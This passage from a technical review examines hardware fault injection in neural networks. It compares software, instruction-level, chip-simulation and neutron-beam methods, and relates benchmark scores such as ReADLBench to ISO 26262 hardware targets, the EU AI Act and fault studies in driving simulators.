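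FP16 and BF16 did about equally badly, even though BF16's worst flip is more than 10³³ times larger. Once a corrupted value is large enough to dominate the others, making it larger changes little. In E4M11, the worst flip multiplies a weight by only 256, as in the E4M3 version of FP8. Haripriya and Tudu call the choice of format a "zero-cost" way to improve reliability, but mainstream GPUs don't calculate in E4M11, so a product would need custom hardware or a conversion step. INT8 has no exponent bits to corrupt, but in their tests it lost more accuracy on the harder tasks.

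### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison should use versions with similar fault-free accuracy or report both accuracies. The EuroSAT networks show what goes wrong otherwise.

The number of exposed bits matters just as much. The LeNet-5 results from Traiola and colleagues give a simple example, with a fault counted as critical if it reduces accuracy by more than 0.5%:

| | 16-bit fixed point | 8-bit fixed point |
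|---|---|---|
| Critical share of flips | 0.29% | 0.30% |
| Bits per million weights | 16 million | 8 million |
| Critical bits per million weights | 46,400 | 24,000 |

The 16-bit version is very slightly better per fault, although the gap is small enough to be chance, but the 8-bit version is clearly better per network because it has about half as many critical bits. If each bit is equally likely to flip, the number of failures per hour depends on the number of critical bits in the network. Most of the 8-bit version's advantage disappears if the designer uses the saved memory for a network with twice as many weights. Accounting for the number of bits also shrinks a gap in the 2020 results, where the 18-bit format had half the unsafe rate of the 10-bit format per fault but only about 14% fewer unsafe faults per weight.

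Researchers also have to decide whether to hold the fault rate per bit or the number of faults constant. *UniCASE* (2026), which proposes a protected format with smaller stored words, injects the same number of faults into every format "to ensure a fair comparison". This gives the smaller words a higher fault rate per bit, so the test is harder on the proposed format than one that uses the same rate for every format. It is a reasonable way to compare the harm per fault, but it doesn't count the benefit that smaller words have fewer faults at the same rate per bit.

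In radiation tests, the hardware determines how many faults occur, so researchers don't have to make this choice. Breier and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a network with one-bit weights on a reprogrammable chip produced 39% fewer wrong outputs than its FP32 counterpart, but a 12% larger share of its wrong outputs were misclassifications. If the 12% is relative, the one-bit network still had about a third fewer misclassifications.

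Finally, the comparison has to cover faults in the same kinds of values for each format. The formats can rank differently depending on whether the faults are in weights, activations, scales, biases, accumulators or the arithmetic circuits. PULP Platform (2026), a chip-design project, injected faults into a simulated processor cluster running FP32, FP16, FP8 and another 16-bit format, and separated the effects of sign, exponent and mantissa faults. Separate results like these are easier to compare than a single average.

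An INT8 version of ReADLBench would need to test faults in the scales and zero points shared by each layer's weights, as well as a shorter list of weight faults. If each of ResNet20's twenty layers has a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point, the network has 800 of these shared bits. The usual sample-size formula gives about 16,500 flips for the whole network, of which only about six would land in a scale or zero point. There is an 86% chance that none would hit the highest exponent bit of a scale. Testing all 800 shared bits separately would make the campaign about 5% larger.

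## Do faults injected in software behave like real hardware faults?

ReADLBench overwrites a stored weight, which imitates a faulty memory cell well. But a chip also contains arithmetic circuits, control circuits and registers, which hold the numbers in use, and a defect in any of these can cause errors that a single wrong weight could not. To study such defects, researchers have to inject faults closer to the hardware, which usually takes far longer.

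### Four levels of fault injection

| Level | What the researcher corrupts | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A stored weight, or an activation passed between layers | Faults in the processor's circuits, and most crashes |
| Machine instructions | A register or the result of an instruction, while a real processor runs the network | Control circuits and buffers that programs cannot access |
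| Chip simulation | Any register or signal in a model of the circuit | Whatever the model leaves out, often the memory and most of the chip |
| Particle beam | The physical chip, at places and times that nobody chooses | The origin of each error, and defects from manufacturing or wear |

An instruction-level tool such as NVBitFI, which works on NVIDIA GPUs, alters the network's machine code. It can, for example, make one bit of a register stick at 1 whenever the program writes to that register. The network still runs on a real GPU, so a corrupted memory address can crash the program.

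Most chip simulations work at the register-transfer level (RTL), a description that engineers write before a chip exists. It specifies what each register holds after every clock cycle, but it may represent a multiplier only as a unit that multiplies two numbers. To simulate a defect inside the multiplier, researchers have to use a gate-level model, which includes the individual logic gates.

In a beam test, the chip runs the network while a facility such as ChipIr in the UK bombards it with neutrons. These neutrons have energies similar to those of atmospheric neutrons, but are about a billion times as numerous. Researchers can see wrong outputs and crashes, but not which circuit a neutron hit.

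Fault-injection methods differ enormously in how long they take. Esposito and colleagues spent about three hours on their software injections, using a cluster of data-centre graphics cards, and about 96 hours on 12,032 instruction-level faults, using a single consumer card. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) put the time needed for an RTL campaign on one matrix multiplication on a GPU at 480,000 hours, or almost 55 years. *ALPRI-FI* (2024) presents a faster simulator that models only the arithmetic circuits at gate level, but it still takes 29 minutes per image.

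Beam time is also scarce. Ahmadilivani and colleagues calculate that testing each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in the beam for one hour would take 5.7 years. They consider this optimistic, because a complex chip may produce no errors during a long test.

### How one defect corrupts many outputs

A wrong weight in a convolutional filter also corrupts many outputs, because the filter uses it at every position in the image. But in that layer, all the errors are in the one channel that the filter produces. A defect in the processor can cause errors in several channels and layers, because the chip uses the same circuits to compute them.

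In an 8×8 systolic array where each unit adds up the products for one output at a time, the first layer of ResNet20 takes 256 rounds, because it has 16,384 outputs (16 channels of 32×32 values). A permanently defective unit can spoil one output in each round. If each round covers eight positions in eight channels, that makes up to 256 wrong outputs across two channels. A stuck weight in that layer can spoil up to 1,024 outputs in one channel, but it doesn't directly corrupt any other layer's calculation, whereas the defective unit can spoil outputs in every layer that runs on the array.

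One flipped bit in a control circuit can corrupt a whole column of units in a systolic array. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in one such array, Gemmini, where a control signal tells a unit to take over the running total of the unit above it. This should happen only while the array is loading or emptying. If a transient fault turns the signal on during a calculation, the unit replaces its own total with its neighbour's and passes the signal down, so every unit below does the same. A tool that changes only weights and activations cannot inject this fault, because the network's software has no variable for the signal.

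Taheri and colleagues' tool, SAFFIRA, uses a mathematical model of the array to trace where a wrong value goes. A corrupted value moves to the next unit one clock cycle later, and a permanent fault corrupts new values at every cycle. In their tests, permanent faults made 78% and 88% of LeNet-5 predictions wrong. Transient faults in three larger networks changed only 1.5% to 4.3% of predictions. Because the networks also differ, fault persistence may not explain the whole gap.

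SAFFIRA ran about 16 simulations per second, compared with 0.007 for an RTL simulation of the same networks. Taheri and colleagues say this speed doesn't reduce accuracy, but they support the claim only with timings. Tonetto and colleagues object that SAFFIRA leaves out control signals and the connections between units.

GPUs have shared circuits too. They run threads, which are parallel copies of a small program, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp share a scheduler, so a single fault in it can corrupt the results of all 32.

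Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, measured the resulting patterns. They ran the operations of the object detector YOLOv3 one at a time on a GPU and flipped single register bits in 360,000 experiments, which produced 137,004 corrupted outputs. In convolution and batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values), 22% to 57% of the corrupted outputs contained more than one wrong value. The three convolutions they tested gave these patterns:

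| Pattern of wrong values | Share of corrupted outputs |
|---|---|
| A single value | 41–51% |
| All or part of one row in one channel | 12–19% |
| The same position in several channels | 21–33% |
| The same position in several channels, plus a row | 12–16% |
| Irregular | 0.2–2% |

A single wrong weight in an ordinary convolution cannot produce either of the two multi-channel patterns in that layer's output, because each weight belongs to one filter, which produces one output channel. These two patterns together make up about 37% to 44% of the corrupted outputs.

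A defect inside a multiplier is harder still to imitate because its effect depends on the two numbers being multiplied, so the same defect may leave one product correct and corrupt the next. In the *ALPRI-FI* simulations, the defect's location within the multiplier also made a large difference. When the fault was near the top bits of the result, accuracy fell significantly once more than about one unit in a thousand had it. When the same kind of fault was five positions lower, the network tolerated it in up to one unit in ten.

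The chip's layout also affects how well a network tolerates faults, and a score for the network alone cannot include this effect. *ALPRI-FI* compares models of three accelerators: Google's TPU, Eyeriss and Origami. At high fault rates, networks on the TPU kept the most accuracy, which the paper attributes to the TPU spreading work more evenly among its units.

### Faults in weights and in GPU instructions

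Esposito and colleagues made the most direct comparison between software and instruction-level injection. They tested LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, each unprotected and with three methods that limit activations to a normal range. In software, they flipped single bits in the weights. At instruction level, they injected every possible stuck-at fault in the registers and arithmetic units used by one chosen thread.

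At most about 10% of the weight faults changed a prediction, compared with up to 31% of the instruction-level faults. The gap depended on the network. The instruction-level rate was up to three times the weight-fault rate for the unprotected MobileNetV2 and almost twice as high for LeNet-5, but the two rates were nearly the same for ResNet18. Injecting faults into the weights also did not expose the crashes and hangs that up to 47.5% of register faults caused.

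A higher failure rate would matter less if the best protection method stayed the same, but the ranking changed. To compare faults of similar severity, the group counted how often each stuck bit actually altered a value, converted this into an error rate, and flipped bits in software at similar rates. For ResNet18, at the highest error rates of up to one bit in 100,000, the accuracies were:

| Protection | No fault | Flipped bits in weights | Stuck-at fault in an arithmetic unit |
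|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.14% | 30.66% | 67.27% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.13% | 41.26% | 50.35% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.80% | 30.64% | 71.70% |
| Ranger | 88.14% | 43.92% | 42.53% |

Ranger gave the best result for faults in weights but the worst for faults in arithmetic units, where it did much worse than no protection. Swap ReLU6 did not help against weight faults but lost only about one point of accuracy under arithmetic faults, although it started from a much lower accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about which method is best overall for MobileNetV2, so it is better evidence that the ranking changes with the type of fault than that any one method is best.

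The group concludes that the instruction-level results are closer to reality because the faults were injected closer to the hardware. This is plausible, but both sets of faults were artificial, and the experiment included no physical test for comparison. It also confined each instruction-level fault to one thread, whereas a real defect in a shared circuit could affect many.

### What neutron beams add

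Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did have a physical reference, because they exposed two generations of NVIDIA GPUs to neutrons while the GPUs ran several networks, each for at least 24 hours. They kept the error rate below one per thousand runs, so that almost every error came from a single particle.

Most errors in matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a network's computation, affected more than one number in the result. Some affected a whole rectangular block of the result, which the researchers attribute to faults in the scheduling or execution of several threads. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration.

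The tests also showed that 8% of silent errors in YOLOv1, an older object detector, changed the detections when error correction (ECC) was off, and 61% did when it was on. ECC repairs many harmless errors in registers and caches but none from the arithmetic and scheduling circuits. The dangerous faults that remain in a product with ECC are therefore mostly of a kind that ReADLBench does not inject.

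The researchers then tried to reproduce the beam results for YOLOv3 by injecting four types of fault into the results of GPU instructions:

- one flipped bit
- one random value
- random values across a whole warp
- zeros across a whole warp

In FP32, the four types combined gave 8.66 times as many critical errors as single bit flips alone. In FP16, the factor was 3.53. From the paper's percentages, the combined injections led to critical errors in about 27% of cases in FP32 and 24% in FP16. The beam figures were 27% and 21%. (The abstract gives 8.66 as the gap between the beam and single flips, which is nearly the same thing in FP32 because the combined result is so close to the beam's.)

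This is good evidence that single bit flips are too mild a model of neutron faults in a GPU, but weaker evidence that these four types are the right ones. Each type received the same number of injections, and the beam test did not show how often each occurs, so a different mix would have given a different total. The injections also used only video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the rates. It is also unclear whether the injection percentages are shares of all injected faults or, as in the beam test, only of those that changed the output.

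The 8.66 figure also can't be used as a correction factor for ReADLBench. The single flips in this study were in the results of instructions, which the network may use only briefly, whereas a flipped weight stays wrong for the whole calculation. The beam tests also avoided errors in the GPU's main memory, where the weights are stored.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues based their warning about easy test images partly on a newer beam test of two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on NVIDIA RTX A2000 cards. The test used sets of 32 images, chosen at random or because the model had especially high or low confidence in its predictions for them. The lowest-confidence images produced on average 7.79 times as many wrong predictions as the random ones.

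The number of errors behind this result was small. Beam researchers report a cross-section, which is the number of errors divided by the number of neutrons per square centimetre:

errors = cross-section × neutrons per cm².

Each configuration received about 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. Multiplying this by the published cross-sections gives about 27 errors for each set of low-confidence images, but only about five for the random set with Swin and two with ViT. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio of 7.79 is very uncertain.

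The same numbers are too small to rank the two models. In the group's software simulations, 2.70% of faults changed Swin's prediction, against 4.47% for ViT. The paper says that Swin was also more reliable in the beam tests, but the published beam results for random and high-confidence images favor ViT. The methods also differ in that only the beam results depend on how often neutrons cause faults in the circuits each model uses.

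Beam tests also reveal little about permanent defects, which matter for cars and aircraft. Neutrons mostly cause transient faults, whereas the silent corruption that data-centre operators report comes largely from defective chips. To study permanent defects, researchers still have to rely on simulation or on chips known to be faulty.

### When software injection overstates the danger

Tonetto and colleagues found that software injection was too pessimistic for transient faults in a systolic array, whereas the GPU studies found it too optimistic. They tested ten INT8 image classifiers with nearly 42 million injected faults. In software, they flipped bits in the inputs of a layer. In their hardware-based method, the network ran in PyTorch, except for the small piece of the calculation containing the fault, which ran in an RTL simulation of an 8×8 array.

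On average, 2.98% of the software faults changed the prediction, compared with 0.55% of the faults in the array:

| Network | Software faults | Faults in the array | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
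| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |

On average, the software rate was more than five times the hardware rate, in large part because of the two transformers. For the eight convolutional networks alone, it was about 2.9 times the hardware rate.

A flip in a layer's input reaches every output that uses that value, while a flip in a register reaches only the units that the value passes through in the array and has no effect if those units multiply it by zero. This probably explains much of the difference. The GPU studies compared relatively mild software faults with hardware faults that persisted or spread to many threads. The direction of the error therefore depends on which two faults a study compares, and no single factor can convert a software score into a hardware one.

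The networks' ranking changed less than their failure rates. Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. But MobileNetV2 was the most fragile network in the array simulation, while under software injection both transformers looked more than three times as fragile as MobileNetV2. The simulation covered only the array, so faults in the chip's memory and main control circuits could change the order again.

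More detailed simulations can also disagree with each other. Ahmadilivani and colleagues used four methods to measure the share of transient faults that corrupted the output of a 4×4×4 tensor core, a GPU-style unit for multiplying small matrices. In FP32, the share was 64% in a logic simulation, 5.3% when a reprogrammable chip imitated the circuit, 87% in a simpler structural model, and 33% in an abstract model of how faults spread.

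The group attributes the gap to differences in the models' register counts and levels of detail. That explanation is fair, but engineers still have estimates that differ by a factor of 16 for the same type of unit. Results from chip simulations therefore need as much scrutiny as results from software, particularly about which circuits the model includes.

### The case for injecting faults in software

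Software injection can reproduce memory faults very accurately. Noto flipped the same activation bits in software and on a reprogrammable chip, using two networks with 2-bit weights. The networks' accuracies in software and on the chip mostly agreed to within half a percentage point, and the largest difference was about 0.8 points. This shows that once researchers have chosen the right bits, it makes little difference whether the network runs in software or on the chip. The chip's faults were deliberate, however, so the experiment does not show that real faults follow the same pattern.

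Software injection is also possible before anyone has built or even chosen a chip, when the network is easiest to change. Another group can repeat the experiment exactly, which is impossible in a beam test because nobody can control which register a neutron hits. Because the faults do not depend on one GPU, the results don't go out of date with the next generation of hardware. A shared benchmark needs most of these qualities, which beam tests almost entirely lack.

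Injected faults can be made more realistic without giving up most of the speed. The 2022 study of error patterns produced CLASSES, a software tool that inserts wrong rows or multi-channel errors into a layer's output at the frequencies measured in the study. For YOLOv3, CLASSES agreed with instruction-level injection in 98.72% of cases on whether the network still detected the right objects. CLASSES took about 15 hours, while a method that used instruction-level injection only for the operation with the fault took 92 hours, and running the whole network through the instruction-level tool would have taken about ten years.

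The agreement is close, but CLASSES took its patterns from the same set of injections that served as the reference. A high score therefore shows that the software reproduces the instruction-level results. It doesn't show that those results match a physical chip. The patterns also come from an old laptop GPU, so a newer one may need new measurements.

### Which conclusions carry over

Results from injecting faults into stored weights apply best to single-bit errors in memory without ECC, because the network uses the same wrong number whether a program, a neutron or a worn cell caused it.

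Very large wrong values also do the most harm outside the weights. In the YOLOv3 injections, random values in a whole warp did the most damage, while zeros in a whole warp did little more damage than single bit flips. A flipped exponent bit is therefore likely to be dangerous in a register as well as in a weight, although other register faults will be dangerous too.

In both software simulations and beam tests, faults change low-confidence predictions more often than high-confidence ones, but the difference is much larger in software. In the simulations of vision transformers, faults changed 51.3% of low-confidence predictions and 1.49% of high-confidence ones, a 34-fold difference. In the beam tests, the difference was about fivefold. A designer can use software to find the vulnerable images but not to predict how often they will fail.

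Large differences in failure rate between networks of a similar type probably remain when faults are injected at a different level, as most of the ranking did in the ENFOR-SA tests. Small differences are less reliable, as are comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers. Absolute failure rates at one level do not apply at another, and injecting faults into weights provides almost no information about how often a processor fault would crash the program.

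The change in the ranking of protection methods is the most serious problem for ReADLBench because comparing these methods is one of its main purposes. A researcher can use the suite to show that a method protects a network against stuck weights, but would have to repeat the test with instruction-level faults or on the intended hardware before claiming that the method protects against defective chips. Ranger's results on ResNet18 show that a method can help in the first test and do harm in the second.

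The close match between PyTorch and TensorFlow may also not hold for processor faults, which Bolchini and colleagues' suite does not inject. They acknowledge that the effects of these faults would depend on how each layer is implemented. For example, a defective multiplier would corrupt different products in direct and Winograd convolution.

Adding processor faults would make the suite less independent of hardware. The fault lists could include wrong rows and multi-channel errors, but how often each should appear depends on the chip and on the software that runs each layer. The suite would need a separate list for each combination of chip and software, with measurements to justify it.

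## What can a benchmark score contribute to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Engineers start from a broad claim, such as "random hardware faults will not stop this car from braking for a pedestrian". They split it into narrower claims until they can support each one with a test, a calculation or a design document.

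A benchmark score can support one narrow claim in a safety case, that most faults in a network's stored weights leave its answers unchanged. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proposes supervising the range of the network's activations as another part of the argument. The safety case's other claims concern how often faults occur, which ones the hardware catches, and how the car responds to a wrong answer.

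### The hardware targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It treats random hardware failures separately from design mistakes because, as Texas Instruments (2020) explains, all electronics eventually fail, so designers can only detect such faults and limit the harm. The standard grades safety goals by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The strictest class, ASIL D, covers functions such as airbags and antilock brakes. The hardware targets are:

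| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric (SPFM) | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric (LFM) | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Hourly failure target (PMHF) | at most 100 FIT | at most 100 FIT | at most 10 FIT |

The first measure is

SPFM = 1 − (rate of faults that violate a safety goal on their own) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware).

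The chip maker Renesas describes the ASIL D target as detecting and mitigating over 99% of single-point faults. In the formula, faults that do no harm even when undetected also count toward the target, and a fault-injection score is evidence of how many such faults there are.

The latent fault metric covers faults that become dangerous only when combined with another fault. In Renesas's example, the circuit that monitors a clock breaks, and then the clock fails.

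The hourly target limits the average probability per hour that random faults violate a safety goal. Ten FIT is 10⁻⁸ per hour. *In Compliance Magazine* notes that the standard also allows an alternative method based on failure rate classes.

A chip can meet the hourly target and still miss the others. Texas Instruments (2021) gives figures for the TCAN1167-Q1, which connects a car's computers to its internal network. Its safety-related parts have a total fault rate of 19.08 FIT, of which 3.67 FIT count towards the hourly target. That is below the 10 FIT limit, but the SPFM is only about 81%, too low even for ASIL B. The limit also covers all the hardware behind a safety goal, so this chip alone would use more than a third of it.

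*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) converts the hourly target into a failure limit for each run of a network. At 0.3 milliseconds per run, the accelerator completes 12 million runs an hour, so a target of 10 FIT allows about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ failures per run. The paper's limits are lower, between 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, apparently because the accelerator gets only part of the chipset's allowance.

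Such a failure is too rare to observe directly in testing, so developers have to calculate its rate with the help of fault injection.

### Newer AI standards and the EU AI Act

The ISO 26262 targets don't cover a network that gives a wrong answer on healthy hardware. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in the dark.

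ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI for road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument that connects the evidence on all three, and it builds on ISO 26262 for the hardware. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, describes methods for using AI in safety functions across industries, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. None of these documents sets a maximum SDC-1 rate.

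Bolchini and colleagues cite Article 15 of the EU AI Act in support of their suite. The article requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists redundancy and backup plans as possible ways to achieve this.

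The same article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It doesn't mention fault injection or set a pass mark, so a provider could offer ReADLBench results as evidence of robustness but could not use them to prove compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, VdA, reports that it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in products or their safety components to 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

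SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Pinsent Masons explains that the delay is meant to give policymakers more time to prepare standards and guidelines.

Article 15 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under the separate vehicle and aviation laws.

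### From one wrong label to the brakes

If a fault makes a car's camera network label a pedestrian as a road sign in one frame, whether the car still brakes depends on the software that uses the label. Much of the evidence on this comes from *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a tool called DriveFI and used it to test driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulators.

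The tracker comes first and links each object to the same object in earlier frames, so one odd label among many "pedestrian" labels has little effect. This protection is weakest when the pedestrian has just come into view and has no history. Jha and colleagues found that one of the most dangerous times for an error was when the software first registered a pedestrian.

Tracking also helps less when the error lasts. In one set of tests, some transient faults caused wrong labels for up to eight frames in a row. A corrupted weight can keep causing wrong labels until the program reloads the weight.

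Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar still detects a solid object where the pedestrian is standing. But if the error occurs after fusion, the software has no other sensor's results left to check it against. Of the 561 errors that DriveFI selected as dangerous in Baidu's software, 15% changed the object's class after fusion, and none changed the camera's own label.

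The planner then chooses a path. NVIDIA's software had a separate network for finding free road, so it could avoid an object even if it mislabeled the object. Baidu's software had no such network and was more vulnerable to lost obstacles.

Finally, the controller turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands. It smooths sudden changes, and later commands can correct earlier ones. In one simulation, the throttle value was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, and the car compensated by braking. In another, also with 30 wrong frames, the errors came too late for the car to stop in time.

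The distance to the pedestrian sets the limit on how long an error can last. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, describe a slow autonomous vehicle that travels at 5.6 metres per second, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 0.164 seconds to react. It needs

5.6 × 0.164 + 5.6² / (2 × 4) ≈ 4.8 metres

to stop. At DriveFI's 7.5 frames per second, each lost frame adds about 0.75 metres. One wrong frame would usually be tolerable, but eight would add 6 metres and more than double the stopping distance.

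In an image classification benchmark, every wrong label counts equally toward the SDC-1 rate, whether the tracker would have corrected it or it would have caused the car to hit someone.

### Fault injection in driving simulators

*Argus* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that tests of isolated components can miss how errors spread through a driving system. Researchers therefore also inject faults while the complete software drives a simulated car.

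In each of 2,400 simulated drives with NVIDIA's software, Jha and colleagues first injected one random fault into the results of GPU instructions. About 1.9% of the faults changed a driving command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None led to a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. With no hazards in 2,400 runs, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 0.19% of such faults are hazardous.

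They then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the car's variables affect one another, to choose errors that would leave the car too little room to stop. Each error set one variable in Baidu's software to a wrong value, such as maximum throttle, for a single frame. The model selected 561 errors in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards in simulation. Random single errors in the software's variables caused no hazards.

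The paper puts the speed-up at 3,690 times by comparing those four hours with the 615 days needed to simulate all 98,400 possible errors in one scenario. This figure leaves out the 54 hours the group spent simulating the selected errors. Including them reduces the speed-up to about 250 times, which is still very useful.

A guided search helps engineers find weaknesses to fix, but the 82% hazard rate among the errors it chose does not estimate the probability that a random fault is hazardous. Checking a system against the hourly target requires an unbiased estimate of that probability, from random injection or another method.

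DriveFI's random tests also assumed that error correction (ECC) protected the memory, so they did not cover corrupted weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, using OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They flipped two bits in the network's weights and left them flipped while OpenPilot drove in a simulator.

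When a search chose which bits to corrupt based on their effect on the car's planned path, 80.5% of runs ended in an accident with the fault starting at a random moment. Starting the fault at a dangerous moment raised this to 85.5%. Timing mattered much less than it did for DriveFI's single-frame errors because the corrupted weights affected every later frame.

Randomly chosen flips caused no accidents, but they were all in sign bits, where a flip usually does little harm, whereas the search could also choose exponent bits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that random flips in weights are harmless to a car.

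The group chose double flips because common ECC cannot correct two wrong bits in the same memory word. But it can detect them, which would let the car reload the weights or hand control to the driver. If the two bits were in different words, ECC would correct both.

Several studies find that faults in perception do less damage than faults in planning or control. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) flipped register bits in driving software running on a real embedded computer connected to a simulator. Faults in the control program reduced the share of completed drives the most, and faults in perception the least.

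The results also depended on the manoeuvre. In the reference tests for their study, when cameras lost 10% of their frames, the car still completed 94% of the drives in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of those in which it overtook one.

Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in Autoware, another open-source driving system, where errors in one control program affected the final output in 80.2% of cases. They recommend less protection for perception and more for control.

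This advice is sound for the harm per fault, but perception runs for much longer than control. The control program takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per cycle, while a vision program takes 42.2 milliseconds. If faults occur in proportion to running time, the vision program receives over 400 times as many, and would cause as many wrong commands as the control program even if only 0.19% of its faults led to one.

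Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the perception software's output instead of injecting faults into the hardware. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with false perceptions. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions.

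Engineers could combine such results with fault injection if they knew how often hardware faults cause each kind of error. ReADLBench can't provide these rates because it has no object detector.

### From a score to failures per hour

The failure-rate formula connects a benchmark score to the hourly target, but most of its inputs must come from other sources. For ResNet20, the exhaustive campaign gave an SDC-1 rate of 1.16% for stuck-at faults. Half of those faults match the stored bit and so have no effect, which means the rate for bit flips should be about twice as high, or 2.32%. The calculation treats this share of wrong classifications as the share of harmful faults, which is reasonable if a few faults cause nearly every image to be misclassified.

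| Input | Value | Source | FIT without ECC | FIT with ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in the weights | 8.59 million | Benchmark suite | – | – |
| Raw fault rate | 4,788 FIT per million bits | Published SRAM figure | 41,115 | 41,115 |
| Share of faults that get past the memory's protection | 100% without ECC, 0.1% with it | Assumed | 41,115 | 41.1 |
| Share of faults that make answers wrong | 2.32% | Fault-injection campaign | 954 | 0.95 |
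| Share that a runtime check misses | 10% | Assumed | 95 | 0.095 |
| Share of undetected faults that are dangerous | 30% | Assumed | 29 | 0.029 |

ECC reduces the failure rate due to the network's weights alone from almost three times the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT to about 0.3% of that limit, but it doesn't change the benchmark score.

However, the unprotected network easily meets the SPFM target. Only 29 of its 41,115 FIT are dangerous, so its SPFM is 99.93%. Harmless bits in a large memory raise this percentage, just as useless instructions raised the harmless share in the "Hi" program. An engineer who cited only the SPFM would miss that the hourly rate of dangerous failures is too high.

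The benchmark score is the best-measured rate in the table, but other inputs affect the result far more. A difference of 0.28 points, the gap between two retrained copies of ResNet20, would change the hourly rate by about a quarter. The assumed ECC changes it a thousandfold, and replacing the SRAM figure with the published DRAM figure lowers it by a factor of 84,000.

ECC also changes which faults matter. The campaign measured the effects of single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. If the code can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two, an error that escapes it typically has at least three. If each of three wrong bits acted independently, the harmful share would be roughly 7% rather than 2.32%, but a suite with only single-bit faults can't test this.

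The 30% share for dangerous faults is the weakest assumption. It is close to the 26% and 37% that Laskar and colleagues found among changed predictions, but a corrupted weight can cause wrong predictions in frame after frame, which makes at least one dangerous error very likely if the car keeps driving. With a share of 100%, the unprotected network would reach 95 FIT. A better estimate would come from simulated drives in which random weight faults persist as long as they would in the product.

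A benchmark suite can help with one of the assumed inputs. Developers can run their runtime check against the published fault list and measure how many harmful weight faults it catches. Faults in the check itself count towards the latent fault metric and would still need separate tests.

ResNet20 is also much smaller than most networks a car would use. A network with 25 million weights has about 93 times as many bits. At the same rates, its total would be about 2,700 FIT without ECC and 2.7 FIT with it. Even the lower figure is more than a quarter of the allowance for the whole braking function.

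None of these totals includes the processor. Silent incidents on ByteDance's GPUs average about 500 FIT, which is 50 times the ASIL D limit. Those chips are larger and run under heavier loads than a car's, and few of the incidents would be dangerous on the road. Even so, a car's developer needs a comparable measurement for the car's own chip to complete the hourly total.
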